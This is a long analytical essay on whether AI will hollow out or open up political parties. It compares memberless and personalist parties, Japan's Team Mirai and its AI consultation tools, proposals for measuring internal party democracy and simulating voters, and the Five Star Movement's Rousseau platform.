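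Political scientists call this type a business-firm party. Mazzoleni and Voerman (2017) explain in *Memberless parties* that it uses opinion polls instead of members to learn what people want, and relies more on private money than on the state. Many of its few members hold public office. Berlusconi lost power within a year and then lost the 1996 election. He later gave the party a conventional membership and local branches, which suggests that television and company staff were enough to win once but not to build a lasting party.

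Geert Wilders took a more extreme approach with the Dutch PVV, which he founded in 2006. Its only formal members are Wilders and a foundation he controls. He feared that admitting others would bring the kind of infiltration and quarrels that had destroyed the Pim Fortuyn List, an earlier Dutch populist party. His ally Martin Bosma later defended the structure on principle, arguing that a party without members answers directly to the voters. Wilders controls the candidate list and the programme. His legislators and volunteers give their time and risk their reputations, but they have no vote within the party.

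The PVV also shows the limits of the cartel explanation. Its parliamentary group gets public money, but the party cannot claim the other subsidies because it has no members, so it depends on donations. Wilders could do without members because news organisations repeated his provocative statements and Twitter posts, which gave him free publicity.

Mazzoleni and Voerman observed that people in the PVV who disagree with Wilders have no procedure for resolving the dispute and can only leave. By early 2015, dozens of its representatives, at every level, had broken with the party. The largest parliamentary split came in January 2026, three months after an election that cut the party from 37 seats to 26. Seven of the 26 MPs left, led by Gidi Markuszower. They wanted the party to admit members and cooperate more with others. IamExpat's *Biggest Dutch opposition party PVV splinters as seven MPs form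 new party* reports that they also wanted Wilders to step down as leader. They wrote in their letter that voters' needs should not depend on one man's decisions, according to *Wilders kaotas parteimässu järel Hollandi suurima opositsioonijõu koha*, a report by Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR.

Wilders called it an attempted coup and said the MPs had given him until July to hand over to Markuszower. According to News' *Seven far-right Dutch lawmakers leave Geert Wilders’ party* (2026), Markuszower denied that it was a takeover and told reporters that Wilders had refused to discuss the group's plan. Wilders stayed and still opposes having members, although Dutch MPs are debating whether to make parties admit them.

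The rebels kept their seats. On 1 December 2026 the PVV still had 19 MPs and Markuszower's group had seven, according to the vote count in De Dagelijkse Standaard's *PVV blokkeert wolfvrije gebieden met D66 en PRO* (2026). Wilders seems to have kept most of the voters. A poll taken the day before put the PVV on 22 seats and the breakaway group on none, according to the full 150-seat breakdown in Welingelichte Kringen's *50PLUS van 2 naar 6 zetels in peiling De Hond*. Wilders kept control of the party despite losing more than a quarter of his MPs and their votes in parliament.

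Other leaders have used even older technology to manage without members. The Lega dei Ticinesi, a party in the Swiss canton of Ticino, made the businessman Giuliano Bignasca president for life at a founding meeting of three people in 1991. Its general assembly never met. Bignasca reached voters through a free weekly newspaper, and when he died in 2013 his brother inherited the party's name. Two years later, the party won about 28 per cent of the vote in the cantonal election.

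Emmanuel Macron's En Marche, by contrast, let anyone join online for free, even members of other parties. Macron was France's economy minister when he founded it in April 2016, and its initials were his own. That summer, volunteers went door to door with a questionnaire, while a data firm helped choose the neighbourhoods and analyse the answers. Macron won the presidency in May 2017, and a month later his party won 308 of the 577 seats in the National Assembly. A national committee had chosen its candidates. That November, about a hundred members resigned together, complaining that the party had no internal democracy.

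En Marche counts against the argument that AI will take away party members' influence, because Macron needed thousands of volunteers and still gave them little say. They had joined individually, had no strong branches through which to bargain, and mostly could not leave as a group. Members seem to need an organisation of their own to turn their work into influence, so automating the work of members who lack one would take little power from them.

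### What AI could still take away

These parties show that a leader can dominate a party without AI, but AI may still make a difference because each leader had an unusual advantage. Berlusconi owned television channels, Bignasca published a newspaper, Wilders was famous for his attacks on Islam, and Macron was a former minister who ran for president while the older parties were in trouble. Few politicians have anything similar. Mazzoleni and Voerman found that the two memberless parties ran less professional campaigns than business-firm parties, mainly because they lacked money. Cheap AI could supply some of the research, writing and advertising that such parties could not afford, so more leaders might be able to copy these parties.

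Electoral rules also helped leaders manage with few local campaigners. The Netherlands is a single constituency, as is Ticino in cantonal elections, so candidates lower down the list can win seats on the leader's popularity without campaigning much themselves. Where each district elects its own member, candidates usually need people to run a local campaign. If AI can do that work, it is likely to matter more in countries such as Britain and the United States than in the Netherlands.

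The claim that members had stopped working is also exaggerated. Van Haute found that members still do more of the demanding campaign work than other supporters, and parties that lose members tend to hire more staff. Those volunteers and employees are much of what remains of the party outside parliament. An employee is less independent than a member because the leader can dismiss her, but she can still refuse an order. A party that has already lost most of its members may have few other people who could refuse. AI might therefore do more damage than television did for each job it replaces, even if it replaces fewer people.

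Legislators are harder to replace because AI cannot vote in parliament, though it might weaken their bargaining position. The PVV had no members to lose, but Wilders still needed people to fill its seats, and seven of them left the party and kept their seats.

So AI probably adds little to the hollowing of parties like the PVV, where almost nobody but the legislators has any influence to lose. It is unclear whether AI hollows out parties that still have active branches, independent staff and some say for members. A study could test this by following a group of such parties for several years and recording how much campaign work each hands over to AI, how many staff and volunteers it keeps, and whether members and regional bodies can still choose candidates and remove the leader.

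If three in ten of the parties that use AI heavily took candidate selection away from their members over five years, and three in ten of the light users did the same, AI would have added little to a decline that was already under way. If the figures were seven in ten for heavy users and three in ten for light users, and both groups had been changing at the same rate before, that would be good evidence that AI was taking the decline further. Leaders who already want more control may be quicker to buy AI tools, so the evidence would also have to show that parties lost staff and volunteers after the tools arrived and before members lost their powers.

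## The argument that AI could open parties to members and newcomers

Leaders may buy AI tools so that they can manage with fewer people, but a party can also use these tools to hear from more members and voters. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, describe a Japanese party, Team Mirai, that is trying to do this. They report that its founder, the software engineer Takahiro Anno, wants very many voters to help write policy, and that AI has let his small team build the software for it. Novelli, Formisano and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence for the Internal Democracy of Political Parties*, claim that AI could also measure how democratic a party is internally. If all this is right, members might gain new kinds of influence even as their threat to leave loses force.

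### Team Mirai's rise

Anno ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024, aged 33, without a party or any money for advertising. He came fifth out of 56 candidates, with more than 150,000 votes. He used AI to collect and summarise the views of very many people, a method called broad listening. A study-trip report from the city of Hamada (浜田市) breaks it into three steps. Anno's volunteers, Team Anno, analysed social media posts to find out what concerned voters. They invited changes to the manifesto on an online board, and updated the manifesto 85 times. They also trained an AI avatar on the manifesto, and the avatar answered 8,600 questions, many of them during a 17-day livestream.

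Team Anno became the base for Team Mirai ("Team Future"), which Anno founded in May 2025. That July he won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament. In the lower-house election of February 2026 the party took 3.8 million votes, or 6.7 per cent, according to Internazionale's *Gli informatici entrano in politica* (2026). It ran only 14 candidates and won 11 seats, having hoped for five.

The tools may have helped, but the result has other possible explanations. Most parties were promising to cut the consumption tax, and Team Mirai opposed a cut. The Japan News' *Japan’s Team Mirai Secures 11 Seats in Its 1st Lower House Election* (2026) reports that Anno suggested the party had become the choice of voters who saw no need for a cut. He was also a well-known engineer who gave street speeches all over the country. All eleven seats came from the proportional part of the ballot, where a small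 party can win seats without winning any district.

AI did not replace the party's volunteers either. The party clearly still wanted human labour, and used software to get more of it. In *Inversiones en IA e innovación, la receta para Japón*, an interview by Asta Alares for the Spanish news agency EFE, Anno said that his supporters' activity sustains the party. Much of that activity runs through an app called the Action Board, which gives people points and a place on a leader board for putting up posters, handing out flyers, helping at events or sharing the party's posts. By late November 2025 more than 19,000 users had logged over 240,000 actions, about 13 each. Before the February election the app was recording about 100,000 actions a day, according to Schneier on Security's *Team Mirai and Democracy*. Sharing a post counts as an action, so the total is a poor measure of how much canvassing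 people did.

### How a suggestion reaches the manifesto

Team Mirai listens in two main ways, one of which is an AI interviewer for consultations. The party chooses a topic and posts a link on social media, and a chatbot asks each person open questions and follows up on the answers. By 7 December 2025 it had held more than 8,200 interviews on about fifteen topics. Nearly a third of the interview time was spent on a bill to shrink the Diet. In one forty-minute session, the chatbot asked why a smaller Diet would better reflect what people want, and whether it would matter if only proportional seats were cut. The respondent had little interest in such details and kept saying that politicians had to show they could reform themselves. The software condensed more than 36,000 messages from this consultation into thirteen findings, with citations to individual comments. The party publishes the sessions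 anonymously, so outsiders can check the summary against them.

The reported total of about 5,000 hours averages 37 minutes per interview, which is odd because Schneier and Sanders found that most conversations were short. A few very long sessions could explain the high average, or perhaps people left the page open. The number of hours is therefore a poor guide to how seriously people took part.

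The other route is to propose changes to the manifesto. When Schneier and Sanders asked Anno for a suggestion that had made a difference, he picked one from July 2024. A user called sumersummer800 proposed public funding for pregnant women to be vaccinated against RSV, a virus that affects the lungs. The user made the change on GitHub, a site where programmers propose edits to shared files, and could see it in the manifesto a day later. Japan has since adopted the policy, though not necessarily because of Anno's manifesto.

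Few voters know how to use GitHub, so the team built a chatbot called Idobata. A suggestion now travels like this:

1. A voter tells the chatbot what should change. The voter decides what to raise.
2. The chatbot turns the conversation into a proposed amendment and files it on GitHub. AI does the drafting.
3. Other people can read the proposal and argue about it, but they cannot adopt it.
4. Anno decides whether to accept it.
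5. If he does, the new text goes into the manifesto, where the voter can see it.

Version 1.0 of the party's manifesto, in 2025, drew about 9,700 suggestions, and Anno accepted 348 of them, or 3.6 per cent. The chatbot filed 98 per cent of the suggestions, but Anno accepted only 190 of these, about 2 per cent. People filed the other roughly 200 without it, and Anno accepted 158, about four in five. The chatbot therefore made it much easier to send a suggestion than to get one adopted. The gap doesn't prove that Anno neglected ordinary voters, because some of the people who filed without the chatbot were probably experienced volunteers correcting errors.

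For the February 2026 election, the party's policy app collected more than 38,000 questions and more than 6,000 suggestions. People sent dozens of ideas about the consumption tax, but the party decided to keep the rate unchanged and instead offered a child tax credit and lower social insurance contributions.

### Being heard is not a veto

Anno acknowledges that he makes the final decisions. Branch delegates in a mass party could vote down the leader's programme at a congress, whereas voters who use Idobata can only ask for changes. In the exit and voice model, the app makes it easier for voters to complain but does not increase what the leader loses if they leave. They also complain individually and, like Macron's volunteers, have no strong branches behind them.

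For example, Anno's own judgement settled his party's position on the size of the Diet. In October 2026 three parties agreed to cut 31 proportional seats from the lower house. Anno opposed the plan, arguing that it would make it harder for newcomers and new parties to emerge, as J-CAST ニュース's *「新人や新しい政党が出てきにくくなる」安野貴博氏、比例31削減に反対* (2026) reports. In a November poll, 57.7 per cent supported the cut and 14.4 per cent opposed it, according to Jiji Press' *内閣支持率微増４２．８％*. Anno may well be right, though his party also has an obvious interest in keeping those seats.

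Team Mirai's members have some formal say. At its first convention, in July 2026, the party adopted its plan of activities by a vote on its own app. How much power such a vote gives members depends on who drafts the plan and whether members can amend it or replace the leader. It also depends on who runs the software, which was a source of conflict over the Five Star Movement's Rousseau platform.

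People choose whether to answer an app, so those who do may differ from everyone else. Even if all 8,200 interviews had been with different Team Mirai voters, they would have covered only about 0.2 per cent of the people who voted for it in February. Anno accepts this, and also that the AI may distort what people tell it. He says he doesn't count answers as votes and uses them to find views he would otherwise have missed. That is a sensible use, because a good idea about vaccines is worth having whoever sends it, but he can't learn from the answers what most supporters want. Party members were never a representative sample either, but they could hold a leader to account because they had votes.

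Sandri and colleagues worry about the further possibility of new parties in which algorithms that respond to people's preferences replace participation, and people are left to curate the results and give the party a human face. A dispute over Team Mirai's 2025 manifesto hints at how this might happen. Akio Hoshi had proposed a new section on human rights, which set off a long discussion. nishio (2025) reports in *Polis of the discussion in Mr. Hoshi's PR* that OpenAI's o3 model then turned the discussion into 30 short statements for people to vote on. That makes a long argument easier to join, but people were voting on an AI system's versions of what others had said. nishio thought the phrase "human rights" was too abstract for a productive discussion because people interpreted it so differently.

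Denmark's Synthetic Party is the extreme case. It used machine learning to build a programme from the policies of Danish fringe parties since 1970, and its figurehead is a chatbot called Leader Lars. It hopes to represent the roughly 20 per cent of Danes who don't vote. In *Synthetic Politics*, Guglielmo, Staunæs and Malý counted 56 artificial political figures and assistants between 2000 and 2025, nearly four-fifths of them since 2022. Most of the 56 are not party leaders, as the list includes campaign avatars and government spokespersons. Team Mirai's candidates, legislators and leader, by contrast, are all human.

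### Whether newcomers can compete

Team Mirai shows that a new party can enter parliament quickly, but doing so wasn't especially cheap. The party spent ¥186 million (about $1.1 million) in 2025, according to its first accounts, reported in 日本時事新聞's *チームみらい本部、初の収支報告で支出1億8619万円 ネット広告に4096万円* (2026). Nearly half of that went on online advertising (¥41 million) and the deposits that candidates must pay to stand for the upper house (¥45 million), and better software can't reduce the deposits. When Anno ran with almost no money in 2024, he came fifth.

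AI probably saved the party most on engineering. Its developers rely heavily on Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, and Anno has remained lead engineer for some of the apps while sitting in the Diet. His upper-house seat brought the party roughly $1 million in public funding, part of which he used to hire engineers, and the figure rose to about $5 million after February's election. *Team Mirai*, an encyclopedia article, puts the party's membership at 2,600 in February 2026. With around $1,900 of public money per member, a walkout by a few hundred members would barely affect the party's budget, and in that respect Team Mirai already looks like a cartel party.

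The party has used its seats to bargain with both the government and the opposition. In autumn 2025 it reached a policy agreement with the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and voted for an extra budget. In 2026 it worked with the Communists and a centrist party on a bill on patients' medical costs, and with the nationalist party Sanseito on a bill to ban donations from companies and other organisations. It also joined other opposition parties in boycotting debates in protest at what they saw as the government's heavy-handed running of the Diet. It then won a clause on information technology in a government bill to create a second capital and backed the bill, which other opposition parties voted against. One opposition legislator said the ruling parties had simply won over an inexperienced party, according to Jiji Press's *みらい、政権との距離課題*.

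That record makes Team Mirai at most a modest check on the government. The ruling bloc lacks a majority in the upper house and wants the party's support there, according to Jiji Press' *Team Mirai Faces Challenge of How to Confront Takaichi Govt*, but Team Mirai has only one upper house seat. Its growth has also slowed. After the February election, Anno thought the party could triple its representation at the next elections, but in July it decided against rapid expansion and planned to limit its candidates in the spring 2027 local elections. Its support fell from 1.7 per cent in October, according to Jiji Press' *内閣支持率４２％に下落*, to 1.0 per cent in November. The drop could easily be chance, since the November figure represents about eleven of some 1,140 respondents. Nearly six in ten respondents supported no party.

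If AI makes it easier to found a party, it may also make it easier to found one around a single person. A founder used to need colleagues to write the programme, answer letters and recruit helpers, and some of them later became rivals. Anno founded Team Mirai, leads it, decides what goes in its manifesto and still writes some of its software. Most of its legislators are newcomers, and the eleven in the lower house have no district of their own to rely on for support. Unlike Wilders's party, Team Mirai has members and publishes far more of its workings, but its openness depends heavily on Anno's goodwill.

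Anno's answer to part of this is to make most of Team Mirai's software open source, so that anyone can copy and run it. He bases this on his study of Taiwan's public consultation platform, Join, which people used less after its champion, the digital minister Audrey Tang, left the government and it lost its engineering support. He concluded that such tools have to work without a charismatic leader. He calls Team Mirai a "utility party" that provides infrastructure for everyone. The rival Democratic Party for the People has launched its own Action Board, and Anno says the LDP has agreed to use two of his tools, one that explains bills and another that shows where political money goes.

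Open software gives rivals a chance to catch up, and in principle dissident members could run their own copy. However, the tools these two parties have adopted organise volunteers or inform the public, and neither party is known to have adopted the one that lets voters propose changes to the manifesto. A leader can easily use the parts that bring in free labour without those that invite criticism.

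### Measuring democracy inside parties

Members and voters could more easily resist a leader's growing control of their party if they could see it happening. Researchers now measure internal democracy mostly from party rules, questionnaires and what parties choose to disclose. The largest dataset, the Political Party Database, covers 410 parties in 51 countries, but its two rounds of data end in 2019, and rules can differ a lot from practice. For instance, researchers can learn from the rules that 712 of the 4,763 delegates who chose the US Democrats' presidential candidate in 2016 were free to ignore the primary results, but not how they used that freedom.

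Novelli and colleagues propose using machine learning to fill such gaps. Software could compare each of those delegates' votes with the primary results and search their public statements for reasons. It could flag a party whose reported turnout in internal elections jumps from the usual 60 per cent to 95 per cent, so that someone can check for fraud. It could also map who communicates with whom and who controls the money, to show whether power is moving from the branches to headquarters.

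Another of their measures is entropy, which describes how unpredictable a party's decisions are. In a simple version, if a share *p* of internal votes goes the leader's way, the entropy is

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

A leader who wins 60 votes out of 100 gives a value of 0.97, close to the maximum of 1. A leader who wins 98 gives 0.14, which suggests tight control. But a leader who loses 98 also gives 0.14, so researchers must check who is winning. They would also need to know why, since members may vote with their leader out of agreement or fear, and a leader who fears defeat may never put a proposal to the vote.

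Scores can also mislead by rating a party as democratic when nobody can challenge its leader. An index by Gideon Rahat and Assaf Shapira gives parties up to 30 points for participation, 20 each for competition and representation, and 15 each for responsiveness and transparency. A party needs 61 points to count as democratic. A party with excellent apps and no way to challenge its leader might earn 27 points for participation, 10 for representation, 12 for responsiveness, 13.5 for transparency and none for competition, which adds up to 62.5.

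These methods also need data, which parties may refuse to share and social media companies have made harder for researchers to get. Novelli and colleagues point out that outsiders could still assess an unwilling party from public material, and that rivals might do so to embarrass it. Such assessments could be useful to members because a leader cannot easily stop them, but a rival has an incentive to choose the least flattering measure. The proposal is also theoretical, and although better measurement would give members evidence, it would not give them any power to act on it.

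### When a party may simulate its voters

Some AI tools let a party test ideas without consulting real people. Parties often use focus groups for this, usually six to ten people who discuss a topic together. AI can imitate such a group in hours at a fraction of the cost. In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) argue that whether a party can responsibly rely on the imitation depends on what the party wants to learn and how much harm a mistake would do.

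| Purpose | Stakes | What the party needs |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how people form political views together | Any | A human focus group, with AI only assisting |
| Comparing messages | Low: internal ideas only | AI characters are enough, even without data on real voters |
| Comparing messages | Medium: limited, reversible decisions | Simulations based on real data, with people correcting them |
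| Comparing messages | High: paid advertising or targeting | Human-corrected simulations to choose what to test, then real groups or experiments before use |

The limits reflect known weaknesses of language models, which tend to be agreeable, drift out of character and leave out minority views. In simulated debates between opposing partisans, they have slipped back towards their usual moderate tone. A party that relied on them to understand its voters could miss the anger or unusual opinions it most needed to hear about.

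Novelli and colleagues illustrate the approach with an invented campaign choosing between three messages. Message A does best in the simulation, but real swing voters respond most strongly to B, and their doubts about A differ from the simulated ones. The campaign picks B, uses simulations to look for possible attacks on it, finds a weakness over cost and tests a revised version on real people.

They would ban some uses outright, including simulating a rival's voters to design attacks on that rival, refining messages meant to keep people from voting, and perfecting disinformation. They admit that someone would have to enforce these bans.

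Even permitted uses can change a party. Staff who rarely run real focus groups gradually lose the skill of interpreting them, and a leader or faction can repeat a cheap simulation until it gives the answer they want. Novelli and colleagues therefore want separate teams to commission and interpret each simulation, and they want someone inside the party to have the power to demand a human focus group. In a personalist party, the leader could dismiss anyone who made that demand.

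## Who held control in Italy's Five Star Movement

A party that consults its members online can still control the questions, the membership list and the count. The best-documented case is Italy's Five Star Movement, which held 209 online votes between 2012 and 2020, on matters ranging from local candidates to coalition governments. For most of that time, the comedian Beppe Grillo, a co-founder, controlled the party's name and logo, while the other co-founder's family ran the software. Grillo and the family had both lost their positions by the end of 2024, but it is less clear that their power passed to the members.

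Gerbaudo's *Are digital parties more democratic than traditional parties?* (2019), the leading account of digital parties, argues that power is concentrated in the leader and the membership as a whole. A dominant leader decides when to hold a vote and what to ask, and the whole membership answers online. Branches no longer recruit members or keep the membership lists, so few people are left between the leader and each member. Gerbaudo calls this "reactive democracy" because members respond to finished proposals much as people on social media click "like". Elsewhere, Gerbaudo describes the "hyperleader", who gives followers someone to identify with as membership organisations decline.

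Gerbaudo judges these parties by whether members can shape proposals or only ratify them, who words the questions, who chooses the timing, and how often members defeat the leadership.

### A party with an owner

Grillo started a political blog in 2005. Gianroberto Casaleggio, head of the web company Casaleggio Associati, managed the blog and encouraged its readers to form local groups through Meetup, a website for arranging meetings. At first Grillo tried to influence the existing parties. He took his readers' proposals to Prime Minister Romano Prodi in 2006, without result, and in 2009 the centre-left Democratic Party refused to let him stand in its leadership primary.

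That October Grillo announced the new party alone on the stage of a Milan theatre. As Biancalana (2022) recounts in *Political Parties and the Challenge of Disintermediation*, members never discussed or voted on the party's founding document, the "Non-statute". Grillo owned the party's symbol, his website was its official headquarters, and the party had no procedure for removing him. It also had no branches, executive or congress. Anyone who belonged to no other party could join online for free, and elected representatives could serve at most two terms.

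Casaleggio Associati did the work of a party headquarters. It registered members, ran the online votes and checked the paperwork of local groups that wanted to stand for election. One activist guessed that about fifteen people did this work, all on the company's payroll. The party's central office was in effect a private firm that members had no control over. Silvio Berlusconi's Forza Italia had also relied on company staff, but it never gave ordinary members so many votes.

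Local groups had more freedom. They met in person, ran street stalls and usually chose their own candidates and programmes, but they needed permission to use the party's name on the ballot. In Genoa in 2017, local members picked Marika Cassimatis as their candidate for mayor, but Grillo refused to let her use the party's symbol. *Which organization for which party?* (Vittori 2020) describes a second vote in which members from all over Italy could either back the runner-up or keep the party out of the election.

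In the 2013 general election the party won 25.6 per cent of the vote and 163 seats in parliament. Most of its new members of parliament had no political experience. They had won their places in an online primary with about 1,400 contenders, some of whom succeeded with fewer than 100 votes. As a group they could have challenged Grillo, but he chose the staff who handled their communications, and they had to rotate the post of group leader. Green parties had used rotation to prevent hierarchies, but Biancalana argues that in a party with a dominant founder it prevented rivals from building a following.

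Parliamentarians who criticised the leadership risked expulsion. In February 2014, 29,883 of the 43,368 members who voted (69 per cent) agreed to expel four senators. Members sided with the leadership in all five expulsion votes between 2013 and 2015, which covered nine parliamentarians. According to Gerbaudo, the party had expelled 37 parliamentarians by 2019, so most of them never faced a members' vote. Expelled parliamentarians kept their seats because the Italian constitution protects representatives from binding instructions.

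### What members could do on Rousseau

In April 2016 the party launched Rousseau, a platform named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who thought citizens should make their own laws. Gianroberto Casaleggio died the same month. His son Davide took over the company and became president of the Rousseau Association, a private body that ran the platform.

Members could use Rousseau to vote, comment on bills, propose laws and take courses on how public bodies work. Councillors could copy one another's motions, and by October 2017 they had shared 2,370 documents. This helped newcomers facing professional politicians.

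Members could not use the party's online platform to talk to one another. Their comments on a bill went to the MP who had written the bill, and other members could rate the comments but not reply. In *Direct Parliamentarianism*, Deseriis (2017) counted 324 bills and more than 70,000 comments between January 2014 and November 2017. MPs answered about 5 per cent of the comments. They were also meant to report on how they had used members' suggestions, but they published reports for only 23 bills, and only six of those reports credited individual members or explained specific changes.

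The average bill drew 446 comments in 2014 and 63 in 2017. The number fell partly because the novelty wore off; the first four bills alone attracted 14,211 comments. Members also had little reason to keep writing to MPs who rarely replied.

The most ambitious feature let members propose laws themselves. A proposal went through five steps:

1. A member filled in a form describing the law and its purpose. Members sent in 6,223 proposals between July 2016 and June 2017.
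2. An MP's staff checked that each proposal was constitutional, affordable, within parliament's powers and consistent with the party's existing bills. Only 1,079 passed, or 17 per cent.
3. Members voted on a batch of between 89 and 193 proposals, usually within nine hours on a single day, and the top two went forward. Turnout was between 12 and 15 per cent.
4. An MP turned each winning proposal into a bill and posted it for comment. About twenty proposals had won their votes by autumn 2017.
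5. The MP was then expected to introduce the bill in parliament. Biancalana, whose account runs to the end of 2020, found that no MP had done so.

Members' bills did not become law before 2018 because the party was in opposition, but nobody had introduced one even after more than two years in government. Members could not check the screening because the party kept rejected proposals private. Understaffing was part of the problem. In September 2017, staff were still working through proposals from February.

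### How often members defeated the leadership

Outsiders could not inspect Rousseau's code, and Deseriis found that only Casaleggio Associati had access to the voter list and the voting records. Members could not confirm that the system had recorded their votes correctly. By autumn 2017, an outside company had certified only two votes, one of which the party had to repeat after an electronic attack. In August 2017, two hackers said they had taken users' data.

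The Local's *The Five Star voting platform that could thwart Italy's coalition deal* reports that the party told critics its database kept a history of every individual vote because the ballots were not secret. This record might help settle a disputed count, but it also let whoever ran the database look up how a member had voted. An MP who opposed an expulsion could not be sure that the leadership would not find out. Deseriis cautions that an unverifiable vote is not necessarily rigged, and the leadership had easier ways to get the result it wanted.

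Only the leadership could call a vote. Members usually got short notice and had between eight and 24 hours to take part. Turnout fell from about 60 per cent in December 2012 to an average of around 30 per cent over the next few years. Membership had grown to about 170,000 by the end of 2020, but the number who voted had not grown with it.

The table lists some of the main national votes, with figures from Biancalana and Gerbaudo.

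| Question | Members' answer | Did the leadership win? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal the crime of illegal immigration? (January 2014) | 63% yes | No | The party's MPs voted for repeal |
| Meet Matteo Renzi, who was forming a government? (February 2014) | 50.5% yes | No | Grillo went, but the meeting lasted a few minutes |
| Join Nigel Farage's group in the European Parliament? (June 2014) | 78.1% yes | Yes | The party joined |
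| Switch to the liberal group? (January 2017) | 78.5% yes | Yes | The liberals turned the party down |
| Govern with the right-wing Lega? (2018) | 94% yes | Yes | The coalition took office |
| Protect the Lega's leader, Matteo Salvini, from prosecution? (February 2019) | 59% yes | Yes | The Senate blocked the case |
| Govern with the Democratic Party? (September 2019) | About 80% yes | Yes | The coalition took office |
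| Contest two regional elections? (November 2019) | Yes | No | The party lost heavily |

Gerbaudo counted more than 40 internal referendums and found only two defeats for the leadership, both in early 2014. Vittori counts at least three, probably because the vote of November 2019 came too late for Gerbaudo to include. The leadership did not always follow a vote it lost. Grillo did not hold a real discussion with Renzi, and he later campaigned for a hard line on immigration despite the members' vote.

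The wording of questions helped the leadership. In 2018 members voted on a "government of change", a phrase that avoided naming the Lega, a party many Five Star voters disliked. Another vote concerned Salvini's decision, as interior minister, to delay letting migrants leave a ship. Members were asked whether the delay had protected a state interest, and a "yes" meant refusing permission to prosecute him. Members also had little control over a text once they had approved it. After the 2018 election, an Italian newspaper found that the party had rewritten parts of the programme, and Gerbaudo reports that the changes softened its most radical positions.

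The leaders' record of winning votes probably exaggerates how much members agreed with them. One person told Biancalana that the leaders did not hold a vote when they feared the result, and Grillo could often go ahead without asking members. Members never voted on the party's new statute of 2017, which created powerful posts and named the people who would fill them. In *The Impact of Online Participation Platforms on the Internal Democracy*, Deseriis and Vittori (2019) studied the Five Star Movement and Spain's Podemos and concluded that the platforms had done little for internal democracy because the leaders controlled the subject, wording and timing of votes.

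### The break with Rousseau

In 2018 the Five Star Movement became Italy's largest party, with 32.7 per cent of the vote. One of its leaders wrote in Noema's *A top leader of Italy's Five Star Movement* that the campaign had cost about 9 cents a vote, and that the internet had made established parties "obsolete and uneconomic". The figure is about $1 million in donations divided by 11 million votes. It excludes the work of local activists and the value of Grillo's fame, so it is weak evidence that the party no longer needed people.

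Giuseppe Conte, a law professor with no political experience, became prime minister, first in coalition with the Lega and then with the Democratic Party. In the 2019 European election the Five Star Movement's share of the vote fell to 17.1 per cent. Its political leader, Luigi Di Maio, resigned in January 2020, and late that year the party held its first real congress, online. About 8,000 members joined regional meetings, which elected 305 delegates. Members asked for many of the layers of organisation that the party's founders had left out, including a collective leadership and official recognition of local groups. They also asked for the power to recall party officials and a formal contract with the Rousseau Association.

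The contract mattered because the 2017 statute required all votes to go through the association, and MPs had to contribute 300 euros a month. Many MPs resented Davide Casaleggio's influence, and some stopped paying. By spring 2021 the association was claiming about 450,000 euros in arrears. It also refused to hand over the membership list, which the party needed for a vote to make Conte its leader.

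In June, Italy's data protection authority ordered the association to give the party its members' data. The two sides settled, and Casaleggio left the party. The party moved its voting to SkyVote, a platform run by an unconnected company. In August, members elected Conte, the only candidate, as president with 92.8 per cent of the vote.

The people who owned the software could delay the party for months but could not keep control of it. MPs could withhold money, another supplier could run the votes, and a regulator could enforce the party's claim to its own list. Under the exit and voice model, the MPs had leverage because the association needed their money and they could go elsewhere. Ordinary members had asked for a contract at the congress but could not enforce the request themselves.

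### How Grillo lost his post

Conte's 2021 statute kept Grillo as guarantor, a post with no fixed term and the power to interpret the party's rules. Removing him was very difficult. Under the 2017 rules, only a guarantee committee could begin the process, and members elected that committee from a list Grillo had drawn up. The result then counted only if more than half of all members voted.

Grillo and Conte fell out in 2024, after the party did poorly in the European election. They disagreed over the party's name and symbol and over the two-term limit, which Grillo wanted to keep. Conte also ended Grillo's consultancy contract, which paid 300,000 euros a year. The party then held a long consultation in which members chosen by lot debated proposals for reform. One proposal was to abolish Grillo's post of guarantor, which would remove him without using the dismissal procedure.

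In November 2024, about 63 per cent of those voting backed abolishing Grillo's post. He used his right to demand a second vote, which would count only if more than half of the members took part. In December, turnout was about 65 per cent, and just over 80 per cent of those voting backed abolition.

These votes are the best evidence that online voting could give members real power. The founder opposed the change and lost twice, and turnout was about double the usual level on Rousseau. Members could also discuss the reforms beforehand, which they never could on Rousseau.

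But Conte's leadership ran the process and controlled the membership list. Before the vote, the party had removed inactive members, leaving about 89,000. Some 58,000 people voted in December, which was well over half of that number but only about a third of the 170,000 members the party had reported in 2020, so the vote would have failed on the old list. The decision about whom to remove also determined how many votes Conte needed, though it is reasonable to remove people who never take part, and many of them might have ignored this vote too.

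Members seem to have had most influence when prominent people in the party disagreed. In 2014, they voted on immigration after two of the party's parliamentarians made a proposal that Grillo and Casaleggio publicly attacked. In 2024, members could choose between the founder and a former prime minister. When the leadership was united, members had only one proposal to consider and no one well known to organise opposition to it.

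Votes since then look more like the earlier ones. Open's *Il M5S della "tabula rasa"* (2026) reports that members voted on foreign policy in September 2026, before the party's three-day gathering in Milan. Of 106,829 members, 45,340 took part, or 42 per cent. Of those, 91.7 per cent opposed sending arms to Ukraine, 94.1 per cent opposed the European rearmament plan, and 98.3 per cent supported the primacy of international law in Gaza. Conte used the results to demand concessions from the other opposition parties with which he hopes to govern.

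Members may sincerely hold these views, since people who disagree with a party's foreign policy tend not to join or stay. But a vote with 98 per cent support does little to restrain a leader. A contested election for Conte's post, or a vote that members called against his wishes, would be a much better test of whether they could remove him as they removed Grillo.

The dispute over ownership also continues. Grillo has brought a civil case over the party's name and symbol, and in July 2026 he accused the party of losing its identity, according to Il Foglio's *Grillo attacks the M5S* (2026). Davide Casaleggio also criticised the party, saying it had lost two voters in three under Conte, according to *Il "de profundis" per il M5S di Conte* (2026) in the right-wing daily Secolo d'Italia. His figure is about right, as the party's vote fell by 60 per cent, from 10.7 million in 2018 to 4.3 million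 in 2022. But its vote had already collapsed in the 2019 European election, two years before Conte became its leader.

### Podemos and the German Pirates

Podemos, a left-wing party that Pablo Iglesias and other academics founded in Spain in 2014, had a more secure voting system and a more conventional structure than the Five Star Movement. It held congresses, elected a central committee and gave members an online forum where they could reply to one another. An outside company ran its ballots on a system that let voters check that their votes were counted correctly. Yet its leaders won all nine referendums it had held by 2019.

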